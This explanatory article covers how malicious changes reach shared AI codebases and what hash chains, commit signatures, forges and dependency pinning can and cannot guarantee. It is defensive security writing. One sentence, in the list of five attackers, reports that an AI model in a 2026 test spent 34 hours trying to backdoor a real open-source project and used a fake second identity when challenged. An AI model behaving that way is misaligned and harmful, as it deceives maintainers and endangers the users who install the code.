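# Signed commits, hash chains and zero-knowledge proofs as defences against malicious updates to shared AI code

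## How a change enters a shared AI codebase, and how it can be malicious

A malicious update is a change that someone makes to software in order to harm the people who run it. Software that strangers build together is an easy target, since anyone may propose a change and most users install the result without reading it. Much AI software is built this way. Developers build the libraries that run models, the scripts that score them and often the models themselves on public websites where other people, and now AI agents, can propose edits. Several cryptographic techniques help maintainers and users decide which edits to trust. Hash chains expose tampering with a project's recorded history, and digital signatures tie a change to the holder of a particular key. A zero-knowledge proof, a newer tool that few projects use for this purpose, convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing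 anything else.

Attackers already use this route. Releases of LiteLLM, an open-source library that gives programs one interface to many AI models, carried credential-stealing malware twice in 2026. They were downloaded over 119,000 times in March, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports about 49,000 downloads in October, a figure from the security company Wiz.

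### An example repository

Suppose a group of volunteers maintains an open repository of AI components. The repository contains an inference library (the code that loads a trained model and runs it on a user's input), an evaluation script that scores the model on a set of test questions, and a file of model weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves).

A harmful change would do different damage in each place. The inference library runs on users' machines with the users' own permissions, so a few added lines could read their passwords. A doctored evaluation script could give a bad model a good score. The weights could carry a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that someone plants in code or a model to use later. Someone reading the weights would have almost no way to spot it. Google described weights as "an uninspectable collection" when it announced a tool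 for signing models in 2025. Some file formats for weights also allow an attacker to include ordinary program code, which runs when the user loads the model.

Ana, a contributor, has noticed that the library loads the weights slowly, and she has a fix of about twenty lines. Ben is one of the maintainers, who decide what goes into the project.

### From Ana's laptop to a user's computer

The volunteers keep their files in Git, the most popular program for recording the history of a codebase. Ana copies the repository to her laptop, edits the loading function and makes a commit. The commit records the state of all the files after her change, along with the author, date, message and a link to the previous commit. Git works out what changed by comparing that state with the previous one. It takes Ana's name and email address from the settings on her laptop and does not check them. It then computes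 a fingerprint from everything in the commit, called the commit hash, and uses it as the commit's name.

People do not want to remember fingerprints, so Git also has refs, which are movable names that point to commits. A branch is a ref for one line of work, and it moves forward each time someone adds a commit. The official version of the example project is on a branch called main, and Ana puts her fix on a separate branch. A tag is a ref that marks one point in the history, typically a release such as version 1.4. By convention a tag stays on the same commit, but it can be moved, so PyPI advises developers who depend on other people's code to refer to that code by commit hash.

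The Git Manual's *gitglossary(7)* defines a repository as a collection of refs together with a database of the objects reachable from them. An object's name is derived from its contents, so nobody can change the object and keep the name, but a ref is a name that can be changed to point to a different object. An attacker who cannot alter a commit may therefore still be able to take the ref that people use to find it and point it at another commit.

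Ana now sends, or pushes, her branch to a forge, a service such as GitHub or GitLab that hosts repositories and controls access to them. The push uploads the commits that the server lacks and moves the server's copy of the branch to her latest commit. To protect other people's work, a push normally fails if the server's latest commit is not an ancestor of hers. A force push overrides that check and can drop commits from the branch's visible history. Ana isn't allowed to push to main, so she pushes to her own copy of the project on the forge and opens a pull request to ask the maintainers to take her branch into theirs.

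Automatic tests run on the proposal, and Ben reads it. Review is the only step where a person looks at what the change does, and how much that person can see depends on the file. Ben can follow twenty lines of Python, but if Ana had replaced the weights, the forge would have shown him little more than that one large binary file had replaced another. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry framework for securing the path from source code to user, lists such unreviewable changes as a separate threat, with the example of an image file that the reviewer sees only as raw binary differences.

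Ben approves the change and presses a button on the forge to merge Ana's branch into main. This usually creates a new commit with two parents, the previous tip of main and the tip of Ana's branch. Forges also offer other methods, such as GitHub's "Rebase and Merge", which writes modified copies of Ana's commits onto main. The commits in the official history then have different hashes from the ones Ana made.

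A week later Ben tags version 1.4, which triggers a build. A rented machine fetches the source, downloads the other packages it needs, runs the build steps and packs the result into a single file. The build service uploads that file to PyPI, the Python Package Index, from which Python's installers download packages. The weights go to a model hub such as Hugging Face. A user then installs the package with one command. Unless the user asks for a fixed version, the installer takes the newest, and PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM's installs worked this way. Ana's twenty lines may therefore be running on users' computers within minutes of release, and hardly any of those users will have opened the repository.

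### What a hash and a signature guarantee

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the input gives a hash that looks unrelated. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Security depends on it being infeasible to construct a different input with the same hash as a given one. A user who knows the right hash of the weights file can therefore download the file from any source, even an untrusted one, recompute the hash and detect any change.

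A hash check works only if the user has the correct hash. If a website offers a doctored file and lists that file's hash next to it, the hashes will match and the user won't detect the change.

Digital signatures close part of that gap. Ana's software generates a private key, which she keeps secret, and a matching public key, which she gives to everyone. The software computes a signature from the private key and a piece of content. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the content, but nobody can feasibly make a signature that fits without the private key. If someone changes the content afterwards, the check fails. A commit signature is a digital signature that Git stores inside the commit.

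A valid signature thus shows that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this content. To conclude that Ana wrote it, one must also know that the public key is Ana's and that nobody else has the private key, and mathematics can't establish either fact. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, GitHub checks most signatures against public keys that users have added to their own accounts, and marks the commit "Verified" if one matches. The link between a key and a person is then about as secure as the person's account.

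### Five attackers

Someone who wants to get harmful code to the project's users can attack at several points along the path. The five below cover most of the possibilities and keep the same numbers throughout.

1. An outsider who impersonates a contributor. This attacker has neither a password nor a key. But since Git copies the author's name from local settings, anyone can make a commit that bears Ana's name and address. The attacker still needs someone to accept the commit, and counts on a reviewer who relaxes at the sight of a familiar name.

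2. A thief of credentials or keys. A stolen forge password or access token lets the thief push, and perhaps approve, as the victim; a stolen signing key lets the thief sign as the victim. These are separate thefts, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other. In the PolinRider campaign, which researchers link to North Korea, malware on a developer's machine uses that developer's access to GitHub to rewrite commits the developer made earlier. It keeps the author, message and date, and force-pushes the result. The security company Apiiro counted at least 7,609 affected repositories under 2,330 accounts, according to ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026).

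3. A dishonest or compromised forge or mirror (a mirror is a server that offers copies of someone else's repository). The forge decides who may push to main, and it also answers everyone who asks what main contains. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, point out that forges have no way to prove that they do this honestly, so users simply have to trust them. A hostile server does not even need to forge anything. It can point main at an older commit, one that still has a security hole, and every signature on it will be genuine, because Git does not sign refs, as *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains. Or it can be selective: in one of SLSA's examples an employee of the hosting company serves malicious source code to a single build machine and the regular version to everyone else.

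4. An intruder in the build and release process. Here the source code on main stays clean and the package does not match it. The intruder might have the build service fetch the source from a different repository, or use one build to replace a tool on the build machine so that the next, innocent build comes out infected. Simplest of all is to skip the build and upload a malicious file straight to the registry, which SLSA rates as the easiest attack of this group. Weights have an equivalent weak stretch between the end of training and the moment when an application loads them, often with several companies handling the file on the way.

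5. An authorised or trusted contributor, human or AI, who submits harmful code. The standard case is XZ Utils, a compression tool in which a developer discovered a backdoor in early 2024. The attacker began with useful commits, won the confidence of a maintainer who was running the project largely alone, and only then added the backdoor, as *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) recounts. AI agents can do something similar. During a test in 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to put a backdoor into a real open-source project, and used a fake second identity when people challenged it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

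One intruder can occupy several of these positions in turn, for instance by stealing a maintainer's token (attacker 2) and using it to change the release process (attacker 4). Attackers 2 and 3 may both end up with an administrator's powers, but attacker 2 has them over the project and attacker 3 has them over the forge. A thief with the project owner's token can switch off the project's rules, but the forge still keeps its logs and returns the same data to everyone. Someone who controls the forge can falsify the logs and return different data to different users.

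### Who, unaltered, harmless

Verifying an update can mean checking who made it, whether it has been altered, or whether it is harmless. The results of these checks are largely independent.

Signatures are evidence of who made a change. If the project accepts only commits signed with a known key, attacker 1 fails, because they are using someone else's name without having that person's key. Someone who steals the key passes the same check, and its innocent owner is then recorded as the author.

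Hashes and signatures help users check that something is unaltered, but users must also specify since when and compared with what. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* divides integrity into source integrity and build integrity, and a project can have the first without the second. For example, Ana's commit can be intact on main while the package on PyPI contains code that was never in the repository. To check how the package was built, a user needs a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and which build process produced a published file. A check for alteration also won't detect a hostile forge passing off an old commit as the latest one, because the commit itself is unaltered.

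Whether a change is harmless depends on what the code does, which its author and history can't establish. Attacker 5 signs malicious code with a genuine key, and it reaches users unaltered. *Generating provenance statements*, from the JavaScript package registry npm, warns that provenance does not guarantee the absence of malicious code. OpenSSF's *Build provenance for all package registries* leaves it to the people who install a package to inspect and judge the source. The threats listed by SLSA include an attacker tricking a reviewer, a reviewer approving a change without reading it, and two insiders colluding. SLSA currently offers no remedy for any of these except stricter review rules against collusion.

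Judging intent from the code is hard even for specialists. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* describes an industry meeting where several participants had given up trying to sort good commits from bad by their source and treated every commit as possibly malicious. Mathematics can help only after someone has replaced "harmless" with a specification, a precise property that the program must satisfy, such as "the loading function never opens a network connection". One can then try to prove that Ana's code has that property. The proof would not rule out a function that deletes the user's files unless the specification also covered files.

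## The hash chain that links commits

A Git history is a hash chain because every commit contains the hash of the commit before it. How much protection this gives depends on what the hash covers and where the user got the reference hash for comparison.

### What a commit contains

*What does a PGP signature on a git commit prove?*, an article on a blog site for Linux kernel developers, prints out a real commit, the one for the kernel's test release 5.8-rc7 of July 2020. It is a few lines of text with these fields:

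- **Tree:** f16e3e4b…, the hash of a listing of the project's top directory.
- **Parent:** 1c8594b8…, the hash of the previous commit. A project's first commit has no parent, and a merge has at least two.
- **Author:** the name, email address and time for the person who wrote the change.
- **Committer:** the same details for the person who made the commit. The two differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that someone sent by email.
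- **Message:** "Linux 5.8-rc7".

A signed commit has one more field, for the signature.

The source code is stored outside the commit. The tree field points to a listing that gives each file's name and the hash of its contents. For each subdirectory, it gives the hash of another listing, and so on down. Editing a file deep inside the project changes the file's hash, and therefore its directory's listing. This changes each listing above it in turn, up to the top listing and the commit.

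Git names an object by hashing its type, its length in bytes, a zero byte and its contents, joined in that order. A file with the word "hello" and a line break is six bytes long, so Git hashes "blob 6" (a blob is Git's term for the contents of a file), a zero byte and the six bytes, and gets a hash that begins ce013625. Without the prefix, the same hash function gives a hash that begins f572d396.

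The signer of a commit signs it without its signature field. Git then inserts the signature and hashes the result (Ginesin, 2026, *Git Hash Chain Malleability*). The commit hash therefore covers the signature too and, as a side effect, one signed commit can have several valid hashes.

### One altered byte

Suppose the example project has only three commits so far. Commit 1 adds a settings file with the line "verify=1", which makes the library check the weights after downloading them. Commits 2 and 3 add other files and leave the settings alone. An attacker now changes the 1 to a 0, but only in commit 1. The hashes in this table are invented and only four characters long:

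| | Tree | Parent | Commit hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit 1, original | 40ab | none | 9d27 |
| Commit 1, altered | 1b76 | none | 60c4 |
| Commit 2, original | 5e03 | 9d27 | b614 |
| Commit 2, rebuilt | 5e03 | 60c4 | d18b |
| Commit 3, original | c8f0 | b614 | 2fa9 |
| Commit 3, rebuilt | c8f0 | d18b | 47ee |

The trees of commits 2 and 3 stay the same, because each commit records the full state of the files and the attacker did not change those later states. But commit 2 contains the hash of commit 1, so its own hash changes, which also changes the hash of commit 3. Anyone who had written down 2fa9 would notice the tampering, even though the project's current files are byte-for-byte identical to the originals.

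The attacker can't hide the change by leaving the old hashes in place, because Git itself computes the names of the objects it downloads. The altered commit would get the name 60c4, and Git would report that 9d27, the parent recorded in commit 2, was missing.

However, the attacker can rebuild commits 2 and 3 as in the table, which takes a fraction of a second and requires no secret. The resulting history is as consistent as the real one and can be detected only by its final hash. The PolinRider malware relies on this when it rewrites commits.

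### What a trusted hash proves

Someone who knows from a reliable source that the project's latest commit is 2fa9 can download the repository from anyone. If the hashes match, the copy is identical to the original, including every earlier version of every file, so the older commits don't need a separate check. Chacon (2026) points out in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* that in a large project, that one hash may cover millions of files, directory listings and commits. It also covers authors' names and dates, but a name that was false in the original will still be false in the copy.

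The chain can't show someone who has no trusted hash whether the history is genuine. A newcomer who downloads the rebuilt history finds that 47ee follows correctly from d18b, and d18b from 60c4. Asking the server for the latest hash does not help, because a dishonest server can point the branch at 47ee.

Users need a source for their first hash, and Courtès (2022) describes how GNU Guix, a Linux distribution with over 20,000 packages, provides one. Guix users receive package definitions through Git. The software includes the hash of a trusted starting commit, and the installation instructions include a step for checking the installer's signature. Someone who skips that check and has a fake installer will trust the wrong history from then on.

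Trust in a starting commit extends to all of its ancestors but not to its descendants. If Ben knows that 9d27 is genuine, Git can confirm that a new commit descends from it, but anybody can download a public commit and build a descendant on top of it. Guix therefore requires an authorised signature on each new commit. The chain still saves Guix a lot of work, because once it has checked a commit it can skip all of that commit's ancestors and check only what is new.

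Guix also uses the chain to prevent downgrades. It normally refuses an update unless the new commit descends from the one the user already has, so a hostile server can't move a user back to an old version with a known vulnerability. The server can still withhold new commits undetected because, as Courtès concedes, Guix has no way to check whether a given commit is the latest one on its branch.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

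A simple hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that an item belongs to a history. If a user has a project's latest hash and wants proof that a commit a million steps back is part of that project, someone has to send every commit in between so the user can recompute each link.

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, needs far less data. To build one from four entries, A, B, C and D, a program first hashes each entry. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same with C and D. Finally, it joins those two results and hashes them to get a single value, the root, which depends on all four entries.

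Someone can prove that C is in the list by sending C with the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. These two hashes are called an inclusion proof. The user hashes C, joins the result with the hash of D and hashes again, then joins that with the joint hash of A and B and hashes a last time. If the final hash equals a root that the user already trusts, C was in the list. To pass off another entry as C, an attacker would have to find different data that leads to the same root, which means breaking the hash function.

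The proof requires one hash per level of the tree, and each level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a tree with n entries needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A million entries need 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes long, so that proof takes up 640 bytes. Two million entries need 21 hashes and a billion need 30. Such short proofs make Merkle trees suitable for transparency logs, which are public, append-only records whose operator cannot quietly alter or remove an entry. A user can check that a release is in the log without downloading the log.

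Git's nested directory listings are a Merkle tree too, though an uneven one. To prove that a file belongs to a commit, one sends the commit and the listing of each directory on the path to the file. Each listing includes the hash of every entry in its directory, so the proof is larger than one from a tree with two branches at each level.

### The weakness of SHA-1

All of this depends on nobody being able to find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash. Git has used the hash function SHA-1 since it began in 2005. Accidental collisions are not a concern, because by Chacon's figures a single project would need about 1.4 septillion (1.4 × 10²⁴) random files before one became likely. But researchers have deliberately produced SHA-1 collisions in two well-known pieces of work.

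In 2017 a team from the Dutch research institute CWI and Google published SHAttered, a pair of PDF files that look different but have the same SHA-1 hash. The two files start with the same bytes, then differ in a short stretch that the researchers had computed at great expense. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes an ending for each so that the hashes match. This is more dangerous because the two files can differ in meaningful ways from the first byte, for example in the name of a key's owner. Chacon estimates that making a collision today costs a few tens of thousands of dollars.

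Neither result lets an attacker replace Ana's existing commit. The attacker would need a second preimage, which is a new input with the same hash as an existing one, and nobody has come near to finding one for SHA-1. In a collision attack, the attacker prepares both versions, submits the harmless one, waits until a maintainer has reviewed and perhaps signed it, and then serves the malicious one under the same hash. A trusted contributor with bad intentions (attacker 5) is well placed to do this, but also needs a server that will hand out the malicious version (attacker 3), because Git doesn't overwrite an object it already has.

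A collision requires a run of random-looking bytes, which would stand out in twenty lines of Python but which nobody would notice in a file of model weights. Git LFS, a common extension for storing large files, prevents such a hidden collision by keeping the file elsewhere and recording its SHA-256 hash in the repository.

The two SHAttered PDFs do not collide in Git, because Git hashes each file with a prefix giving its type and length, but an attacker could prepare a new pair that allows for the prefix. GitHub (2017) responded to SHAttered by blocking colliding files on its own servers and working with the Git project to build the same detection library into Git. While computing a hash, the library checks for traces left by known attack methods, so it can detect one file of a colliding pair without having the other. Git has used this hardened version of SHA-1 since version 2.13.0, but the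 library can't be relied on to catch collisions made by a new method.

The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, add their own protection by writing a SHA-512 hash of the whole directory tree into the message of each commit they sign. Their scripts then check the hash. Courtès considered this for Guix but judged it too demanding to do for every commit.

### The slow move to SHA-256

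The lasting remedy is to replace SHA-1 with SHA-256, for which nobody has found a collision. Git has been able to create repositories that use only SHA-256 since version 2.29, released in October 2020. *Git and SHA-256* (2020) describes a four-stage plan in which this was the last stage, though the developers built it first. The earlier stages, which let people use old and new hashes side by side, are harder. A project may have thousands of copies whose owners won't all convert on the same day, so Git must be able to translate commits between the two hash formats.

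*Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more* (Corbet, 2025) reports that one developer, brian m. carlson, has done almost all of this work. In the autumn of 2025, carlson estimated that the translation code would take 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 were done, and called the schedule unrealistic without more contributors. In a message to Git's mailing list, *When should we release Git 3.0?* (2025), carlson named the unfinished code as a possible reason to delay the release. The translation could also create a new security hole. Notes from a developers' meeting, posted in *SHA-256 and interoperability work* (Blau, 2025), describe a case in which someone pushes one commit under its SHA-1 name and a different commit under the SHA-256 name that should correspond to it. Users of the two systems would then have different histories but believe they had the same one.

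By late 2026 Git is close to making SHA-256 its default, but most projects can't yet use it. Version 3.0 will use SHA-256 for new repositories, according to Git's list of breaking changes. In December, Nesbitt (2026) described a preview of Git 2.98 in *This Week in Source Control*, and the release notes list that version as the third from last before 3.0. DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon*, a company guide last checked in September 2026, reports that the forge software Forgejo fully supports SHA-256 repositories and GitLab supports them experimentally, while GitHub and Bitbucket don't support them at all. An open AI project on GitHub is therefore still on SHA-1. Official pressure may speed up the change. GitLab's *Support for SHA256 repositories* cites a deadline from NIST, the US standards agency, for federal bodies to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

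Chacon, who writes for the Git software company GitButler, expects the switch away from SHA-1 to take users a great deal of time for almost no practical gain, since nobody has shown a workable attack on a real repository. That is a fair description of the current risk. The PolinRider and LiteLLM attackers had no use for a collision, because stolen access took less effort and worked better. The argument for switching is that someone may find a new collision method. The detector covers only known methods, and the migration, which has already taken more than six years, couldn't be completed quickly after such a discovery. The switch won't automatically strengthen old signatures. Git's transition plan expressly excludes this, so they will continue to depend on SHA-1.

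### Pinning a dependency by its hash

For most developers, the practical use of these hashes is pinning dependencies. A dependency is an outside package that a project needs to run or build, and pinning it means recording exactly which version to use. The protection this gives depends on what the developer records.

A tag such as v1.4 gives little protection, because the dependency's owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's password, can point it at a different commit. A project that uses the tag then runs new code even though its own repository has not changed.

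A project that requests code by its full commit hash gets that exact commit or an error, even if an attacker moves the tag or a hostile mirror offers an altered copy. Ginesin confirms that this holds even for signed commits with several valid hashes, because an attacker who makes a new hash for the same content still can't put new content under the old hash. Shortened hashes don't give the same protection. Developers often use only the first seven characters, which allow about 268 million combinations, so a laptop can take just minutes to find a malicious commit whose hash begins the same way. The source of the hash also matters, because GitHub stores a project together with other people's copies of it, and a commit from an attacker's copy can be fetched through the original project's address.

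A content hash pins the downloaded files themselves, wherever they come from. Developers need one for packages from PyPI, because a file there is the product of a build and has no commit hash. If someone at the registry or on the network swaps the file, the hash no longer matches and the installer stops. Nix, a package manager similar to Guix, can combine both methods by recording the commit and a separate hash of the files it fetched. If the second hash uses a stronger function than SHA-1, it would also expose a SHA-1 collision. But a content hash of a built package only guarantees that everyone gets the same file, which may have been malicious from the start.

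Developers also have to pin the dependencies of their dependencies. In October, GitHub (2026) introduced a tool that does this for actions, its name for reusable build steps. An action often calls other actions, and a developer who pins only the outer one leaves the inner ones free to change. The tool writes a lockfile, which lists the exact commit of every action involved, and GitHub runs those commits even if a tag has since moved. GitHub adds that locking does not determine whether a dependency is safe, and advises developers to review the code before they lock it. Even then, an action that downloads another program while it runs can bring in code that is not on the list.

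Pinning blocks good changes as well as bad ones. A pin to an earlier version would have kept the malicious LiteLLM releases off a user's machine, but it would also keep out a release that repairs a security hole, leaving the project vulnerable until somebody updated the hash. Bots can do part of this work. GitHub's Dependabot, for example, proposes new versions and updates the lockfile in the same pull request. Someone still has to read what changed, because a team that merges every such proposal unread is nearly as exposed as one that never pinned anything.

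## Signatures on commits

A pinned hash guarantees that a user gets the same commit every time, but it doesn't show who made the commit. An outsider (attacker 1) can impersonate Ana just by typing in her name and email address. Commit signatures are meant to prevent this, but whether they do depends on how people connect a key to Ana and whether anyone notices when her signature is missing.

### Signing and checking a commit

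Ana's laptop goes through four steps when she makes a signed commit:

1. Git writes out the commit's usual fields, from the tree to the message.
2. Git hands this text to a signing program, which computes a signature from the text and Ana's private key.
3. Git adds the signature to the commit as an extra field named gpgsig.
4. Git hashes the result, signature included, and uses the hash as the commit's name.

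To verify the signature, Git removes the gpgsig field and checks the signature against the remaining text and a given public key. That text contains the hashes of the tree and the parent, so the signature covers every file in the project and all the history before the commit, including commits that Ana has never read. It does not cover the branch or repository name, so anyone can copy her signed commit into another project and the signature will still be valid.

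The signature comes from whoever makes the commit, and the author's name is part of the signed text. If Ben signs a commit that names Ana as its author, the signature check succeeds, but it shows only that the holder of Ben's key put her name there.

A signature check can also succeed without identifying the signer. In an example on a developer's page, *Git Signing with SSH*, Git reports a good signature from a particular key and then adds "No principal matched". A principal is a name that the user has listed next to a key, so here the signature is valid but the user still doesn't know whose key it is.

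### Four ways to tie a key to a person

Git accepts signatures in three formats, OpenPGP, SSH and S/MIME, and the Sigstore project lets developers sign without a long-lived key. These options differ mainly in who vouches that the key belongs to Ana.

OpenPGP is the oldest signature format, and most people use it through the program GPG. An OpenPGP key contains a name and an email address, but its owner typed them in, so someone else has to confirm them. The original plan was a web of trust, in which people sign each other's keys and a stranger follows a chain of these signatures to the key they want to check. Slides from the 2026 FOSDEM conference list other options, such as asking the developer, going to a key-signing party or downloading the key from the developer's GitHub account. GitHub is often the only practical source. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*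 (Holtgrave, Friedrich et al., 2025) studied 50,328 widely used projects and found only about a third of the contributors' PGP keys on public key servers.

Developers already use SSH keys to log in to servers. According to Sigstore's *SSH is the new GPG*, the standard SSH software has been able to sign files since early 2020, and Git can use it to sign commits from version 2.34 on. The setup is simple, but an SSH key has no name or expiry date attached. Each verifier keeps a file that pairs names with public keys.

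Debian developers argued over SSH keys' lack of expiry dates in the mailing-list thread *Does d/watch work for commits signed via ssh?* (2025). One held that the owner can stop using a key and remove it from wherever it was published, such as GitHub. Another objected to leaving Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to manage identities. Removing a key also works only if verifiers check that place again. PGP supports expiry dates, but only 36.6% of the PGP keys that Holtgrave and colleagues collected had one.

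S/MIME relies on the same general kind of certificate as secure websites. An authority checks who Ana is and signs a statement that a particular public key is hers. GitHub describes the format as mainly for large organisations, and accepts a certificate only if it leads back to an authority that Mozilla's browsers trust. Hardly anyone uses S/MIME for open-source work. Holtgrave and colleagues found 538 S/MIME signatures among 1.1 million signatures made by users, and GitHub had accepted only two of the 538.

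Sigstore's method is called keyless signing, although it uses a key that lasts only minutes. A program called Gitsign creates a new key pair on Ana's laptop and asks her to log in to an account she already has. The login service confirms her identity to Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate linking the new public key to that identity. Gitsign then signs the commit, records the signature in a transparency log called Rekor and throws the private key away. The certificate has expired by the time anyone checks the commit, so the verifier uses the log to confirm that Ana signed while the certificate was valid.

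A thief who searches Ana's laptop a week later won't find a signing key. But anyone who takes over her login can sign as her. The public log also permanently links her identity to her commits. The verifier must state which identity and login service to expect. Ginesin points out that Git's ordinary verification command doesn't check these details in the certificate, so a user who runs only that command could accept a signature from the wrong person.

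### What SSH certificates leave open

If verifiers take Ana's SSH keys from her GitHub account, a thief who gets into the account can add another key to the list. In *SSH certificates and git signing*, the developer Matthew Garrett recommends using certificates instead. An organisation signs each member's public key together with the member's name and perhaps a list of groups, so a verifier needs only the organisation's key. Garrett also describes the current limits of using these certificates for commits.

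A user can tell Git to accept every certificate from a given certificate authority, but Git offers little control over whether the certificate must be valid at a particular time, and none over which files its holder may change. GitHub and GitLab accept SSH certificates from people pushing code, but neither lets a project declare that it trusts all commits signed under its own certificate authority. Garrett wrote a separate checker to fill this gap. It also has an option for OpenPGP keys, because commits made through the forge's website or programming interface get an OpenPGP signature, whatever the developer normally uses.

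A certificate also does not help once someone has stolen the private key, since the thief can copy the certificate along with it. Garrett therefore wants the key kept in a security chip, which signs on request but never releases the key. Most modern computers have such a chip.

Storing a signing key in a chip prevents the key from being copied but not from being misused. In *remote commit signing* (2026), a developer describes setting up a Mac to sign commits with a key held in its chip while the developer is forty miles away. These include commits by Claude Code, an AI coding agent, in a session that has been running since morning. A signature from Ana's chip therefore shows that her machine signed the commit, but the change could have come from Ana, her AI agent or malware that can send requests to the chip.

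### GitHub's "Verified" badge

Few people check signatures themselves. Most look at the label GitHub puts next to a commit, which is "Verified" if the signature checks out and "Unverified" if GitHub can't confirm it. An unsigned commit normally has no label, so a reader has to notice that the label is missing.

A sceptical blog post, *Unsigned Commits* (2024), compares commit signing with the history of secure websites. Users began to benefit from website certificates once browsers labelled unprotected sites "Not Secure" and made certificate errors hard to click past, though the cryptography had hardly changed.

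The nearest thing on GitHub is vigilant mode, which Ana can switch on in her account. It changes the labels on commits that name her, as follows:

| Commit naming Ana as author | Vigilant mode off | Vigilant mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Ana made and signed it | Verified | Verified |
| Ben made and signed it | Verified | Partially verified |
| Nobody signed it | No label | Unverified |
| GitHub can't confirm the signature | Unverified | Unverified |

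Only the third row exposes an impersonator. However, the mode is off by default. It also marks all the honest commits a developer made without signing, as Sharma and Kancherla (2025) note in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*. If Ana only started signing last year, a reviewer will see "Unverified" on years of her real work and may learn to ignore the label.

The badge has the weakness Garrett describes, because a thief who gets into Ana's account can add a new key and get a genuine "Verified" badge in her name.

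A commit also keeps its "Verified" badge after the signing key expires or its owner revokes it. GitHub checks the signature once, when someone pushes the commit, and stores the result with the time of the check. It reuses that result when the same commit appears in a copy of the repository. Without the stored result, Ana would lose the badge on all her past commits whenever she replaced a key. But if a thief pushes a malicious commit signed with her key on Monday and she revokes the key on Tuesday, the commit remains "Verified".

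Git's local check has the opposite fault. A user can give it a list of revoked SSH keys, and it then shows every signature from a listed key as invalid, according to draft documentation that Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, reviewed in 2021. This catches the thief's commit but also rejects everything Ana signed with the same key before the theft. Telling them apart requires knowing when the theft took place and when each signature was made. The commit's own date doesn't help, because the thief can set it freely. The time GitHub recorded when it checked the signature is better evidence, if one trusts GitHub.

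### Commits that the forge signs

When Ben merges Ana's branch by pressing a button on the website, GitHub's server can't use the private key on his laptop, so it signs the merge commit with its own key and marks the commit "Verified". With "Rebase and Merge", GitHub doesn't sign at all, and any signatures Ana made on her commits are lost. GitHub made about 73% of the signatures in the projects that Holtgrave and colleagues studied.

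GitHub's signature is evidence that the commit came from GitHub. It can't protect Ben against a dishonest or compromised forge (attacker 3), because the same server creates the commit and signs it. *Towards adding verifiability to web-based Git repositories* (Afzali, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2020) calls the result "a false sense of security" and describes several ways for a server to abuse it. The simplest is to add a backdoor to a file while saving a user's edit.

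In a subtler attack, the forge's server adds no new code. Suppose Ana's branch has two commits, and the second fixes a security hole in the first. Ben asks the server to merge the branch, but it merges only the first commit. Every line in the result is Ana's, but the security hole remains. The server can also show Ben an incomplete list of changes before he approves them.

Afzali and colleagues built le-git-imate, a browser extension that gives users their own evidence of what they asked the server to do. In the first of its two designs, the server still creates the commit and sets its time, so the extension can't predict the commit's exact content. But it can work out most of the other fields, such as the tree and the parents. It puts a record of these into the commit message, which the user controls, and anyone can later compare the record with the commit the server made.

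In the second and stronger design, the extension builds the whole commit inside the browser, signs it with the user's key and sends it to the forge. This produces an ordinary signed commit that Git's standard tools can check. The extension also shows the user what the commit will do. Otherwise, a dishonest web page could disguise a change, and the user's signature would make it look legitimate.

The extension works without the forge's cooperation, but a server can still discard a commit, or drop the newest commits from a branch, without leaving an invalid signature. Detecting this requires a signed record of where each branch should point.

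### Forged names, and how few developers sign

Holtgrave and colleagues pushed a commit to a test repository in the name of Dependabot, GitHub's own update bot, and GitHub displayed it just like the bot's real commits. GitHub does not notify people when someone else commits with their email address. Sharma and Kancherla mention a 2021 case in which attackers pushed malicious commits to the source code of the PHP programming language under the names of legitimate developers.

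An attacker can also take credit for a stranger's past work. GitHub attributes each commit to the account that has registered the author's email address, and lets users claim any unclaimed address without proving that it is theirs. Holtgrave and colleagues studied 25.9 million commits and found that about 3 million belonged to no account. They also found 4,107 email domains that were no longer registered. Someone who buys one of these domains can receive its email, pass GitHub's verification and upload a signing key. GitHub will then mark new commits in the former contributor's name as "Verified".

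GitHub records which account pushed each commit, and Sharma and Kancherla suggest using that information to detect forgeries. But the pusher and the author often differ for innocent reasons, for example when a bot copies commits from another server. Holtgrave and colleagues examined pushes to 7,546 repositories between April and July 2024, and 85.9% had at least one mismatch.

A missing signature would be a better warning if developers normally signed their commits. Holtgrave and colleagues examined every commit in projects chosen by how many other packages depend on them, excluding commits that GitHub had signed itself. They found that 95.4% of committers had never signed a commit and that 72.1% of projects contained no signed commits. The sample leans towards older projects, whose early commits will stay unsigned, so current practice is somewhat better than this. About half of new commits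 in 2023 had a signature, though that figure presumably includes commits signed by GitHub.

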